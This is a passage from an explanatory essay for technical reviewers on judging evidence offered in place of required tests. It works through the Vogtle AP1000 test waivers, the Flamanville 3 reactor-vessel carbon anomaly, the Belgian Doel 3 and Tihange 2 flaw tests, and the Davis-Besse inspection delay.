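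An integrated test can also fail for a reason that nobody has listed. The plant has instruments that monitor the water level at the exchanger's high point, presumably because someone foresaw that gas could collect there and obstruct the flow. But splitting a test into questions doesn't help a reviewer find faults that nobody foresaw, and finding those is a large part of why engineers switch on the whole system before they need it. Twelve satisfactory checks on the parts make such a fault less likely but can't rule it out.

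Regulatory Guide 1.68 describes the kind of initial test programme that the NRC's staff consider adequate. A company may propose something else if it justifies the difference. Southern Nuclear said that its remaining tests still conformed to the guide because they confirmed the physical conditions for natural circulation and the exchanger's ability to transfer heat. The staff disagreed because the guide calls for a natural-circulation test, and without one, they wrote, its guidance "cannot be met". They then considered the package as an alternative to the guide and approved it on that basis.

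Southern Nuclear would have received its amendment either way, but if the staff had accepted its claim of compliance, the record would show Vogtle as a plant that had followed the guide. The next AP1000 owner could have cited it as an ordinary case, and a later reviewer would have had no reason to ask about the missing test. Companies often prefer to say that they still comply, because "compliance" needs less explaining than "alternative". The reviewer should reject a claim of compliance when it is wrong, even if the substitute evidence is good enough.

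The legal part of the same evaluation is less careful. The change also needed an exemption, and in granting it the staff wrote that "no safety-related SSC or function is involved" (an SSC is a structure, system or component). Two pages earlier, they had concluded that the exchanger would perform its safety-related function. The staff probably used stock wording, but someone who read only the exemption findings would misunderstand what the test was for.

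### How tests in China came to count in Georgia

The AP1000's designers always meant some tests to be run only on the first plant, or in a few cases on the first three. These first-plant-only tests study behaviour that should be the same in every plant of the design, such as how the water in the exchanger's tank heats up. The owner of a later plant can rely on the results after showing that they apply there. Southern Nuclear wrote in its 2018 application that these tests are "in addition to" the preoperational tests that every AP1000 unit completes on its own equipment.

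Four Chinese units, two at Sanmen and two at Haiyang, were ahead of Vogtle. In August 2018 Southern Nuclear asked to use their results for three tests: the heating of the exchanger's tank, the vibration of the parts inside the reactor vessel, and the circulation of hot water through the core makeup tanks, which supply water to the reactor in an emergency. The NRC received no public comments and approved this request, LAR 18-019, on 22 January 2019. (One line of its public notice gives the date as 3 August 2018, which is when Southern Nuclear applied.)

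A second request, LAR 19-011, followed in June 2019 and covered four startup tests, including the natural-circulation test of the exchanger. The NRC released its approval that December in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4 Issuance of Amendments* (2019). NRC staff recorded that Southern Nuclear proposed in another request to drop a test of temperature layers in the pipe to the pressuriser, again because Sanmen 1 had completed it.

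Much of the work in these requests went into showing that the foreign tests were sound. Southern Nuclear sent two people to Sanmen 2, one with a background in engineering and the other in operations.

Review staff watched the core makeup tank test and kept a daily record of it. Staff later watched the startup tests from the control room of Sanmen 1. They checked whether the crew followed the approved procedure, how it handled changes and interruptions, and how it recorded data and kept its logs, according to *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019). Witnesses matter because a final report can leave out an abandoned first attempt.

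These witnesses worked for the company that wanted to skip the tests. The NRC conducted its own audit between August and October 2019, reviewing documents in an electronic reading room and holding two telephone conferences.

For two of the startup tests, the auditors matched Vogtle's requirements to numbered steps in the Sanmen procedure. One of these tests checks whether the plant can follow changes in electricity demand. Vogtle's version required the reactor to drop from full power to about half over two hours, stay there for two to ten hours, and climb back over another two. The auditors found a matching Sanmen step for each part, and for the test's objectives, starting conditions and pass criteria. They marked two of the step numbers as corrected, which suggests that someone looked them up. In the other test, which moves single control rods out of line, a detector outside the core gave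 an odd reading. Westinghouse judged it acceptable, and the auditors agreed.

The public report has no such table for the exchanger test. The auditors reviewed Westinghouse's analysis and Southern Nuclear's separate evaluation of the data. One supporting document was described as "preliminary", so the auditors asked for better support. Southern Nuclear pointed them to Westinghouse's final calculation, from December 2018, which satisfied them.

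The Chinese plants had tested under Chinese rules, so Southern Nuclear separately compared the 13 sections of China's quality assurance regulation with the 18 criteria of the American one. Where the Chinese regulation lacked a requirement, Southern Nuclear identified another standard that included it. The auditors asked what had happened at Haiyang when someone found instruments out of calibration, and learned that the credited tests had not used those instruments.

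Southern Nuclear also asked Westinghouse to look for design changes made at only one of the two sites, and Westinghouse found none that would affect the results. Westinghouse was the obvious company to ask because it controlled the design, but it had also written the test specifications, helped to write the procedures and analysed the data. If it had misunderstood something about the exchanger, that misunderstanding could have affected all of this work. Southern Nuclear's own evaluation offered some protection against that.

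The oddest gap was in the application's list of parts that were alike at Sanmen and Vogtle, where Southern Nuclear left out the valves that start the flow through the exchanger. When the auditors asked, the company said on a call that both plants' valves followed the same design specification and quality requirements, and that the application had accidentally omitted the word "valves". Rankin reports that the staff decided a general phrase, "system components used for this test", could reasonably include them. The staff sent no formal request for information.

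The explanation is believable, and the auditors deserve credit for noticing. But the following March, the staff's case for dropping the Vogtle test depended on those same valves, as the main source of resistance when the flow starts. A written correction to the application would have taken Southern Nuclear very little effort. Two makers can also meet the same specification with valves that are not identical.

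### One result, two promises

In December 2019, the natural-circulation test at Sanmen 1 replaced the startup test that Vogtle would otherwise have run as a first-plant-only test. Three months later, it helped replace the preoperational test that each Vogtle unit was otherwise required to run. The two approvals removed the only two tests in which Vogtle would have run the exchanger on natural circulation.

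Using a result twice is reasonable when both promises serve the same purpose. Here the purposes were not quite the same. A first-plant-only test checks whether the AP1000 design works, so the Sanmen result can apply to every AP1000. A preoperational test checks whether the builders assembled a particular plant properly, which no test in China can show about a plant in Georgia. The staff filled that gap with the ITAAC and the smaller tests. Still, when a company cites a result it has already used, the reviewer should ask what the second promise was for and remember that a fault in the result would now undermine both approvals.

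A reviewer who removes a test should also check whether any earlier approvals relied on it. In its 2018 application, Southern Nuclear gave several reasons why Vogtle could safely skip the measurements of the tank heating up, one of which was that Vogtle would still run a natural-circulation test of the exchanger. The NRC approved that request, and about seven months later Southern Nuclear applied to drop the natural-circulation test too. The public part of the 2020 evaluation does not address whether the reasoning in the earlier evaluation still held. It may well have, since the other reasons remained.

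Amendments had already changed the startup test by July 2018, when the NRC released *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2018). They are listed in its title. When a test has changed more than once, the reviewer has to establish which version the other plant ran.

### What outsiders can check

The public can follow the outline of the staff's reasoning but not all of it, because the NRC blacks out information that companies regard as commercially sensitive. The missing passages include much of the discussion of the dropped test, the detailed comparison of forced and natural flow, and part of the argument about the valves. The first of the staff's four findings in support of approval is blacked out completely.

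The NRC's reviewers saw the full text and NRC staff audited supporting documents, but because of the redactions, an outside engineer who doubts the step from forced flow to natural circulation cannot test it. The NRC could have reduced this problem without revealing Westinghouse's figures, for instance by publishing a sentence on what each redacted passage was meant to establish.

It is also hard to find out what Vogtle went on to measure. Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* reports that its subsidiary, Southern Nuclear, had documented all 398 of Unit 3's ITAAC by 29 July 2022. NS Energy reports that all 364 of Unit 4's were complete by 20 July 2023. The revised exchanger test, which used forced flow, was an ITAAC, so both units should have passed it before loading fuel. Neither announcement reports how much heat the exchangers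 removed, the temperatures in their pipes or the resistance of the pipework. Those figures would show how much margin each unit had.

A reviewer can set out the whole comparison in one table. The last column contains what the company is asking the regulator to accept without a test at Vogtle:

| Question | Replacement | What remains untested at Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the flow start? | Supply line above 400°F and return line below 220°F; exchanger more than 26.3 feet above the hot leg; separate valve tests | Whether still water begins to circulate when the valves open with the pumps off |
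| Is the resistance low enough? | Measurement with the pumps running, with a limit of 3.085 × 10⁻⁶ ft/gpm² | Resistance in the first moments, when the water is barely moving |
| Does the exchanger remove enough heat? | Forced-flow test, from at least 350°F to 250°F or below | Heat removal by natural circulation, and in the old test's range of 540°F to 420°F |
| Does the whole system work together? | Natural-circulation test at Sanmen 1; twelve ITAAC on Vogtle's own parts | The full sequence on either unit, including any fault that nobody listed |

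## Check whether a stand-in represents the real thing

Southern Nuclear could use test results from Sanmen because both plants followed the same design, and it could still measure Vogtle's own pipes and valves. A manufacturer has less evidence when a test destroys the part. Testing how well a reactor vessel's steel resists cracking requires cutting out pieces and breaking them, which would leave no vessel to install. The laboratory therefore breaks a similar part, and the reviewer has to judge how well that part represents the one that will go into service.

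French reviewers faced this problem at Flamanville 3, a large EPR-type reactor in Normandy. Areva NP made the reactor vessel for the plant's owner, EDF. The fullest account of the evidence is *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2017), by France's nuclear regulator (ASN) and the public institute that gave it technical advice (IRSN).

### Too much carbon

A reactor vessel is a thick steel cylinder that holds the fuel and its cooling water under pressure. A domed bottom head closes it from below, and a removable closure head sits on top. Areva's Creusot Forge plant forged the domes for Flamanville's two heads in 2006 and 2007, each from an ingot of about 157 tonnes.

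An ingot that size solidifies unevenly. The base sets first, and carbon and some other elements collect in the remaining liquid, so the top, which sets last, contains the most carbon. Metallurgists call this segregation. Forges cut off both ends of the ingot before shaping the rest, but Creusot Forge didn't remove enough, so a patch of carbon-rich steel about a metre across remained at the centre of each dome. Steel of this type normally contains about 0.16% carbon, but measurements on the outside of the Flamanville heads later reached about 0.3%.

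Extra carbon makes steel harder but lowers its toughness, its ability to stop a crack from spreading. Toughness also depends on temperature. Vessel steel stretches before it tears when warm but can snap when cold, and extra carbon raises the temperature at which this change happens. According to ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017), a crack in one of the heads could suddenly spread and break the vessel, and nothing would then cool the fuel. The plant has no other system that could cope with this, so its safety case has to show that the vessel will not break.

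### A test that came too late

A French order of December 2005 required "technical qualification" of large nuclear forgings. The manufacturer had to identify how the steel's properties might vary within a part and show that it controlled that variation. The order sets a benchmark of 60 joules at 0°C in an impact test, which measures how much energy a notched bar absorbs when a swinging hammer breaks it.

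At the end of 2014, Areva reported its results for Flamanville from tests on a dome forged for a planned American reactor, which was in principle representative of the Flamanville domes. Six bars from that dome absorbed 52 joules on average, and the worst absorbed 36. By then Flamanville's bottom head was part of a vessel in its concrete pit. To replace it, EDF would have had to lift the vessel out and rebuild part of the surrounding structure, which Areva and EDF estimated would take 86 months.

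The tests came so late because Areva had decided during manufacture that it didn't need to measure carbon in the domes themselves or test for its effects there. ASN and IRSN thought a proper analysis would probably have led Areva to do both. Areva could have taken samples of the real steel when it bored the vessel's openings, and it later needed stand-ins partly because it hadn't.

ASN's *Evaluation of the conformity of the Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel* (2015) pointed out that other processes, including the one used for the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland, would have avoided the problem. ASN found that Areva had failed to meet the qualification requirement, and nothing Areva did later changed that finding. French rules allow ASN to authorise equipment that misses a requirement if the manufacturer justifies its request and shows that it has adequately controlled the risk. ASN also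 told Areva to study the alternatives, including new heads.

### What Areva offered instead

Areva set out to show that the steel was tough enough for its job even with the extra carbon. The argument needed three quantities: the size of the largest crack that might be present, the stress that heat and pressure could put on that crack, and the toughness of the carbon-rich steel. ASN gives the formula that combines them:

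reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress on the crack)

If the reserve factor is above 1, the steel is tough enough to keep the crack from starting to grow, even after the required safety factor is applied.

Areva could assess the first two quantities without destructive tests. Its inspections found no cracks of concern, so it assumed one 10 mm deep, slightly larger than any its ultrasonic inspection might miss. For the stresses, it looked for events that would suddenly heat or chill the vessel. Only the toughness had to be measured on other domes.

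ASN accepted this approach in principle on 14 December 2015, before the main tests. Areva had proposed to cut up two domes, one forged for Hinkley Point in England and the other for the American project. ASN judged them representative of the Flamanville closure head because of their chemical composition, their manufacturing specifications and the carbon on their surfaces. For the bottom head, it noted that surface measurements couldn't show how deep the carbon went.

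ASN's letter also said what would count against the argument. Areva's fracture calculations would give the highest temperature at which the steel could turn brittle and still be safe, and the tests had to show it turning brittle only at a lower temperature. If they didn't, ASN wrote, the result would "seriously undermine" the demonstration. If the tests revealed a weakness that carbon hadn't caused, Areva would have to argue again that the stand-ins were representative, this time for the new cause. Areva also had to keep every offcut and broken specimen in case someone wanted to investigate further.

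The letter assumed, as Areva expected, that the excess carbon stopped before the middle of the dome's thickness. In early 2016 Areva reported that the carbon went deeper. ASN had already written that Areva would have to revise its case if this happened, so they did not need to argue about whether it mattered. Areva added a third dome, the American one in which it had discovered the problem, and took samples from deeper in the steel. ASN then asked Areva to analyse cracks on the inner surface too.

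ASN let Areva keep building the closure head during the tests, which could have weakened ASN's position because each month of work made rejection more expensive. But ASN warned that it might still reject both heads, so Areva at least couldn't later claim that ASN had already accepted the parts.

### Breaking three domes

Areva cut each stand-in in half to see how deep the carbon went, then cut the carbon-rich part into blocks and slices. It mapped the carbon on each slice before deciding where to take specimens, and ASN had to approve the sampling plan before Areva could go on. The laboratories then ran 1,722 mechanical tests:

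- 907 measured toughness directly, by loading specimens that already contained a crack.
- 574 were impact tests.
- 145 pulled specimens apart to measure their strength.
- 96 were drop-weight tests, in which a weight falls on a bar with a notched weld at lower and lower temperatures until the bar breaks.

Chemists also carried out 1,503 analyses on broken specimens, which helped confirm that each one had come from the carbon-rich zone. ASN and IRSN compared the amount of testing with that of large international research programmes.

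Where carbon varied too much between specimens, Areva based its interpretation on those with the most carbon. A reviewer should normally worry when a company drops data after a test, but here leaving out the lower-carbon specimens made the steel look worse.

The results supported Areva's claim that carbon caused the weakness. The steel turned brittle at a higher temperature than normal, but it broke in the ways engineers expect of vessel steel. One specimen, CT1UST310, instead cracked along the boundaries between the grains of the metal, and nobody could explain why. Its toughness was still 50% above the minimum on the reference curve. Areva promised to examine it further and report by the end of September 2017.

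### How alike were the domes?

Areva argued that the steel's toughness depended mainly on how much carbon it contained and how fast it had cooled when the forge plunged it into water to harden it. Areva compared the five domes on both factors.

All five domes came from the same type of ingot, within two tonnes of the same weight. The forge cut 18% to 20% off the top of each ingot and took five to seven minutes to move each dome from the oven to the water. Areva also worked out where in the ingot the metal of each finished dome had been, and concluded that the stand-ins came from slightly worse positions than the Flamanville heads.

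Some comparisons used the real heads. Areva could measure carbon on their outer surfaces, and it had steel from their rims, where manufacturers normally take samples. The table gives the highest surface carbon Areva measured and the temperature at which the rim steel turned brittle in drop-weight tests (lower temperatures are better).

| Dome | Year forged | Highest surface carbon | Brittle below (rim steel) |
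|---|---|---|---|
| Flamanville closure head | 2006 | 0.314% | −30°C |
| Flamanville bottom head | 2007 | 0.298% | −20°C |
| American closure head | 2009 | 0.296% | −35°C |
| American bottom head | 2010–11 | 0.317% | −30°C |
| Hinkley Point closure head | 2013 | 0.294% | −45°C |

The carbon figures are close, but the rim steel is less reassuring. Every stand-in was at −30°C or better, while the Flamanville bottom head was worse, at −20°C. In direct toughness tests on rim steel, the Flamanville closure head came last of the five. Areva called its toughness excellent by the usual standards for such steel, which may be true, but a reviewer would still prefer stand-ins slightly worse than the real part.

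ASN and IRSN found the argument satisfactory overall but listed several weaknesses. The forge had made the stand-in domes over seven years for different customers. Oversight of these domes had not followed French nuclear rules, and the reviewers had not seen its conclusions. Areva had calculated the cooling rates because nobody had measured them. The most important weakness was that nobody could measure the carbon inside the Flamanville heads or the toughness of their carbon-rich steel, so the comparison had to rely on other properties that should correlate with those two.

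They required a cautious estimate. Areva started with 5°C, the highest temperature at which carbon-rich steel from any stand-in had turned brittle. To correct for differences between the stand-ins and each real head, it added the largest gap between the temperatures at which their rim steel turned brittle. For the bottom head, this was 25°C, the difference between −20°C and −45°C. The correction assumes that a head with worse steel at the rim also has worse steel at the centre, by about as much. ASN and IRSN also tried starting with the temperature for each Flamanville head's own rim steel and adding the largest shift that carbon had caused in any stand-in. On their figures, this gives a result 5°C lower, so Areva's method was more cautious.

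The records behind the comparison also had problems. In 2016 Areva found irregularities in Creusot Forge's files. One internal file on the Flamanville closure head listed impact results of 52, 96 and 32 joules at −20°C, labelled "unofficial results". The final manufacturing report listed 102, 96 and 92. Even the lower results met the construction code, but a reviewer relying on the final report would have had the wrong impression of the steel's toughness.

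At the reviewers' request, Areva repeated several of the plant's tests under outside supervision, including the drop-weight tests on rim steel. Creusot Forge had used unsuitable procedures for some of the drop-weight tests. Those tests mattered because the correction of 15°C or 25°C came from them. The new results met the code and did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

### Departures from the test programme

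A programme of this size will not go exactly to plan, and a reviewer needs to know who decides which departures matter. ASN appointed an inspection company, Bureau Veritas Exploitation, to watch the work. The company observed every test in most categories and estimated its total effort at about 2,300 working days.

Areva and its subcontractors reported 62 deviations to the inspectors, who raised 30 observations and three formal nonconformities themselves. The inspectors, ASN and IRSN all examined Areva's response to every deviation, and ASN and IRSN considered each response appropriate. The inspectors expressed some reservations, which the reviewers decided had no effect on the case. ASN made an unannounced visit to Areva's laboratory in Erlangen, Germany, and found nothing serious.

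The published report counts the deviations by site but doesn't describe them. An outsider can't tell whether the 23 at one British laboratory were mislabelled specimens or something that affected the results. A one-line description of each would have filled two or three pages.

Using outside laboratories also reduced the need to trust Areva. ASN had asked for an independent laboratory to do some of the mechanical tests, and Areva used two, in Belgium and Britain, alongside its own in Erlangen. Their results were consistent with Erlangen's. Erlangen did all the tests on warm steel because the other two couldn't test at 330°C, so those results had no independent check.

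### The margins that were left

The calculation for a crack on the outer surface, at the end of 60 years' operation, went as follows:

| Step | Closure head | Bottom head |
|---|---|---|
| Highest brittle temperature in the stand-ins | 5°C | 5°C |
| Correction for the real head | +15°C | +25°C |
| Allowance for ageing | +15°C | +15°C |
| Estimated brittle temperature | 35°C | 45°C |
| Highest temperature the calculations allow | 74°C | 60°C |
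| Lowest reserve factor in the original design | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Lowest reserve factor with the extra carbon | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Both heads passed, but the bottom head's lowest reserve factor fell from 2.3 to 1.1. The calculation already includes a safety factor, assumes a crack that nobody has found and uses pessimistic figures for the steel, so a factor of 1.1 doesn't mean the vessel would be within 10% of breaking. Using the direct toughness measurements in place of the drop-weight results raises the factor to 1.5. Still, the extra carbon used up most of the margin the designers had intended to keep for surprises. IRSN's own calculations did not contradict Areva's.

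Areva also tried a crack 20 mm deep, twice the original size. The lowest reserve factor was again 1.1, but this time Areva used the less pessimistic toughness figure. A reviewer who didn't know about that change might wrongly conclude from the matching results that crack size hardly mattered.

The allowance for ageing was the least certain part. Steel can become more brittle after decades at high temperature, and nobody had studied this in vessel steel with so much carbon. EDF planned to heat samples to 375°C for 39,000 hours (about four and a half years) to represent 60 years at no more than 330°C. This substitution of heat for time needs the same scrutiny as the domes, because the hotter samples might age differently. At the request of ASN and IRSN, EDF agreed to keep another 18 samples at 350°C for about 17 years, although the reactor would start long before those results were available.

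### Inspect one head, replace the other

Areva argued that the heads needed no special inspections in service, because they had no dangerous cracks and no known process would create any. ASN and IRSN accepted both premises but disagreed with the conclusion, because inspections and leak checks at French reactors had several times found kinds of cracking that nobody had predicted, sometimes soon after start-up.

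They also objected on principle. A vessel that must never break is supposed to be protected both by high-quality manufacture and by inspections that catch any later damage. Areva had weakened the first protection. Its tests could show that the steel was adequate, but they couldn't raise it to the quality originally required, so EDF had to strengthen the inspections.

EDF first offered ultrasonic inspections of the bottom head that would find cracks only if they lay within 3° of one of two directions. The reviewers calculated that this covered less than 7% of possible orientations. They suggested adding probes or making several passes with the probes at different angles. The closure head was harder to inspect because more than a hundred tubes run through it. Areva estimated that inspectors could cover about half of the places where a crack might start at the edge of a tube hole, and EDF could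 not promise better coverage for years.

In its formal opinion of 10 October 2017, ASN allowed EDF to use the bottom head if it carried out inspections that would find cracks at right angles to the surface, in any direction, within 20 mm of the inner and outer surfaces. EDF had to repeat these inspections at each full requalification of the reactor's main cooling circuit. ASN (2017) did not allow EDF to use the closure head after 31 December 2024, citing the lack of a proven inspection method.

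EDF had to replace the closure head even though its steel had the larger margin, 1.6 against 1.1. The decision makes sense once inspection is part of the safety case. A reviewer can accept a small margin if someone keeps checking that its assumptions hold, and that margin may deserve more trust than a larger one that nobody can check.

ASN based the date on the time needed to make a new closure head, not on a calculation of how fast a crack might grow. It explained that this would take about seven years, so the head could be ready by the end of 2024. It then judged that operating without inspections until then was acceptable, because it knew of no mechanism that would create or spread a crack quickly. This order of reasoning is a little uncomfortable because the safety argument fits the delivery date so neatly, but the limit did prevent a temporary acceptance from becoming a 60-year one.

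One fair objection is that the procedure rewarded Areva for testing late. If Areva had found the excess carbon in 2007, it could have forged new domes without having to remove an installed vessel, and ASN would have had little reason to accept the existing ones. ASN replied, in effect, that French rules allow a manufacturer to prove by other means that its steel is tough enough, and that Areva had done so under heavy supervision. That answers the question of whether the vessel is safe, but it does less to discourage other manufacturers from delaying an awkward test until the part is installed.

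In 2023, ASN extended the deadline, agreeing that EDF could replace the closure head during the reactor's first long shutdown, which EDF then planned for autumn 2026. Flamanville 3 was years late and first supplied the grid in December 2024, days before the original deadline would have required EDF to stop using the head. The delay makes the extension easier to defend, because heat and pressure do their damage while a reactor operates, and the old head would operate for about two years instead of the six or so that EDF's schedule had implied in 2017. Reviewers could avoid this sort of renegotiation by saying whether a time limit counts calendar years or years of use.

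### When the stand-in does worse than expected

At Flamanville, the case for using the heads depended on the stand-ins, so Areva and ASN both wanted them to count as representative. The operator of two other reactors, in Belgium, had a reason to argue that a stand-in was not representative.

In 2012, ultrasonic inspections found thousands of small flaws in the vessel walls of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2. Specialists concluded that hydrogen had caused the flaws during forging. The flaws lay close to the fuel, where neutrons gradually make steel more brittle. The Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), allowed the reactors to restart in 2013 but required the operator, Electrabel, to test irradiated steel with the same kind of flaw.

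Electrabel couldn't cut samples from the vessels, so it used steel, known as VB395, from a French steam generator part that the maker had rejected because of hydrogen flaws. After irradiation in a Belgian research reactor, the steel was more brittle than the standard formulas predicted, and Electrabel shut down both plants in March 2014. They stayed shut for more than a year and a half.

Electrabel had to explain the result, so it tested a German steel that also contained hydrogen flaws. That steel behaved as predicted, and Electrabel concluded that VB395 was an outlier that did not represent the two vessels. It added VB395's extra embrittlement to its safety calculations anyway, and the vessels still passed. FANC accepted the case in November 2015 and required further inspections of the flaws.

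Electrabel's conclusion may be right, but it had chosen VB395 as a suitable stand-in before the test and rejected it after a bad result. If VB395 had behaved as predicted, Electrabel would have had no reason to look for differences between it and the vessels, and would probably have included the result in the safety case as supporting evidence. A company that questions its stand-ins only after bad results will tend to keep the ones that give good results, whether or not they represent the real thing.

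The reviewer can reduce this bias by asking the company to write down beforehand which properties must match and what finding would show the stand-in is unsuitable. ASN did some of this in its 2015 letter, though only after the first bad result from the American dome. Measurements on the real heads soon showed similar carbon levels, so Areva could no longer dismiss that dome as unrepresentative. Electrabel had no comparable measurement, because nobody could check from outside the vessels whether they had become as brittle as VB395.

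If a company rejects a stand-in after a bad result, it should identify a difference that explains the result and then test whether that difference has the claimed effect. A second material that does well shows that the first result isn't universal, but not which of the two materials the vessel resembles. Until someone settles that, the safest course is to keep the bad result in the calculation, as Electrabel did. FANC could then approve the restart without relying entirely on the claim that VB395 was unusual. Doel 3 closed permanently in 2022 and Tihange 2 in early 2023, so someone could now, in principle, cut up the vessels to find out which material they resemble.

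## Check calculations and old records offered in place of an inspection

Areva couldn't test the carbon-rich steel in the Flamanville heads without destroying them. The owner of Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, had an easier option in 2001, which was to shut the reactor down and look. Instead it offered the NRC a risk calculation, the results of earlier inspections and some interim precautions. The NRC let the reactor run for seven weeks after the date it had wanted the inspection done by. When the owner did look, it found a hole the size of a pineapple in the removable head on top of the reactor vessel.

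The NRC had asked for the inspection, but the owner, FirstEnergy, had not promised it, so it was not quite a committed test. The reviewers still faced the same kind of decision, and Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later went through their files. Most of what follows comes from GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

### Cracks in the nozzles

The head at Davis-Besse was more than six inches thick, and 69 tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the reactor. The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that can crack in hot reactor water. An axial crack runs along the nozzle and lets water seep out. A circumferential crack runs around the nozzle and is more dangerous, because the pressure inside the reactor could snap the nozzle off and shoot it out of the head, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

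In spring 2001 inspectors found large circumferential cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of similar reactors. The NRC asked those with the most susceptible reactors either to plan an inspection by 31 December or to explain why their reactors would meet the safety requirements until they were inspected. All but two owners planned to inspect in time. One wanted to wait until mid-January, and the NRC agreed because that reactor had already been shut down for about a month in the autumn. The other, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when it was going to shut down its reactor for refuelling anyway.

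The NRC had good reason to expect cracks and leaks in the nozzles at Davis-Besse. The company that built the plant's reactor had built six others, and all six had cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy hadn't recently looked at every nozzle at Davis-Besse, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the vessel.

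However, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for breaking that rule, and only a shutdown could provide the proof. Its staff therefore drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they used the guidance for licence amendments, which has five safety principles. In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first, which was to follow the existing inspection requirements. Those requirements did not include removing the insulation that hid some of the nozzles.

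### A week in November

On 21 November the draft order went to the NRC's commissioners for their information. About a week later the NRC told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything that would persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy made an offer:

- It would lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F (from 318°C to 314°C), to slow the cracking.
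- It would name an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off.
- It would shut down by 16 February instead of 31 March.

The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly affect a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think a dedicated operator would significantly reduce the risk, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the job to someone with other duties. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, later wrote that the agency had quickly cleared up this misunderstanding and that it had not affected the risk assessment. The two accounts seem incompatible unless the staff never included the operator's benefit in their figures.

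GAO found no formal analysis of how the three measures changed the staff's view of the five principles. A reviewer who has just rejected a case should write down which objection each new offer addresses. Otherwise a compromise on the date can seem to resolve the technical objections.

### The risk calculation

The NRC estimated the risk by multiplying two probabilities. It put the chance that a nozzle would crack and break off at about 1 in 50 a year, based partly on information from FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy also supplied the second figure, a chance of about 1 in 370 that such a break would damage the reactor core.

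added risk of core damage per year = 0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054

That is about 1 in 18,500 a year, roughly as large as the plant's whole estimated risk of core damage from everything else. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC's written assessment gave a figure of about 5 in a million. (Taking seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure gives about 7 in a million.) GAO compared both results with the NRC's own guidance:

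| Kind of change | Estimate for Davis-Besse | What the guidance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to a plant | 54 in a million per year | Generally refuse at 10 in a million or more |
| Temporary relaxation of a requirement | 5 in a million in total | Unacceptable above 0.5 in a million |

The calculation offered in support of the delay failed both tests, the second by a factor of ten. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. That argument may be defensible, but nobody recorded it when the NRC made the decision. Officials also denied that they had used this estimate, but it is the one in the assessment they sent to FirstEnergy a year later, and GAO found nothing in the files to support their denial.

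The calculation also counted only circumferential cracks that might break a nozzle. Three engineering professors who advised GAO thought the estimate too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion. Reactor water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks, it usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that don't harm steel. But if some stays wet, the acid concentrates as the water evaporates and can then corrode carbon steel quickly. Axial cracks make this more likely because they open more paths for leaks and have long crevices where the acid can collect.

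The professors also criticised the NRC for giving no range of uncertainty. They thought an honest range would probably have been so wide that the estimate was of little use. The 1-in-50 figure depended on how fast cracks were growing in nozzles that nobody had recently examined and that the inspection was meant to examine.

### The hole

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002. The NRC (2002) later sent a team to the site and published its account. Ultrasonic tests found cracks in five nozzles, and in three of them axial cracks went through the wall. On 5 March workers were repairing nozzle 3 when their machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted and was leaning on its neighbour because the steel that should have held it in place was gone.

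The next day, after clearing away boric acid, they found a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. It went through the full 6.63 inches of steel and stopped at the stainless steel lining, which was about a third of an inch thick. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold the pressure, but it had been holding it and had bulged upwards by about an eighth of an inch. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head might have lasted another two to 13 months.

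The bulletin was about cracks, and nobody had asked FirstEnergy to look for a hole. People found the hole because they were working on the actual part and something moved that should not have. A calculation can't reveal a fault like this because it covers only faults that someone has thought of. The smaller tests that replaced Vogtle's cooling test have the same weakness.

According to GAO, the NRC's team concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years, so the hole would have been there for a December inspection to find. But in 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned another analysis, by the consultancy Exponent, for an insurance dispute. Exponent concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. This concerned the NRC because it differed from the company's own earlier account of the cause. The analysis also calls for care because a quick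 and unforeseeable failure might suit a company making an insurance claim, though that doesn't make it wrong. Neither account supports delaying the inspection, because the reactor ran for seven weeks with a large hole in its head if the corrosion was slow, and much of the hole may have formed during those weeks if it was fast.

### What the Inspector General found, and the Commission's reply

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from inside, reported in December 2002 that the decision to allow the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant down, and that the staff had not recorded the analysis behind their decision. According to his report, the head of the NRC's reactor office told investigators he had never intended to issue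 the draft order, because he lacked a regulatory basis.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) replied for the Commission that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the interim measures.

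Much of his reply is persuasive. The bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, so 31 December was not a fixed deadline. The draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to make its case, and he had no doubt that the NRC would have issued it in that case. No senior staff member remembered the head of the reactor office expressing the doubts that the Inspector General attributed to him.

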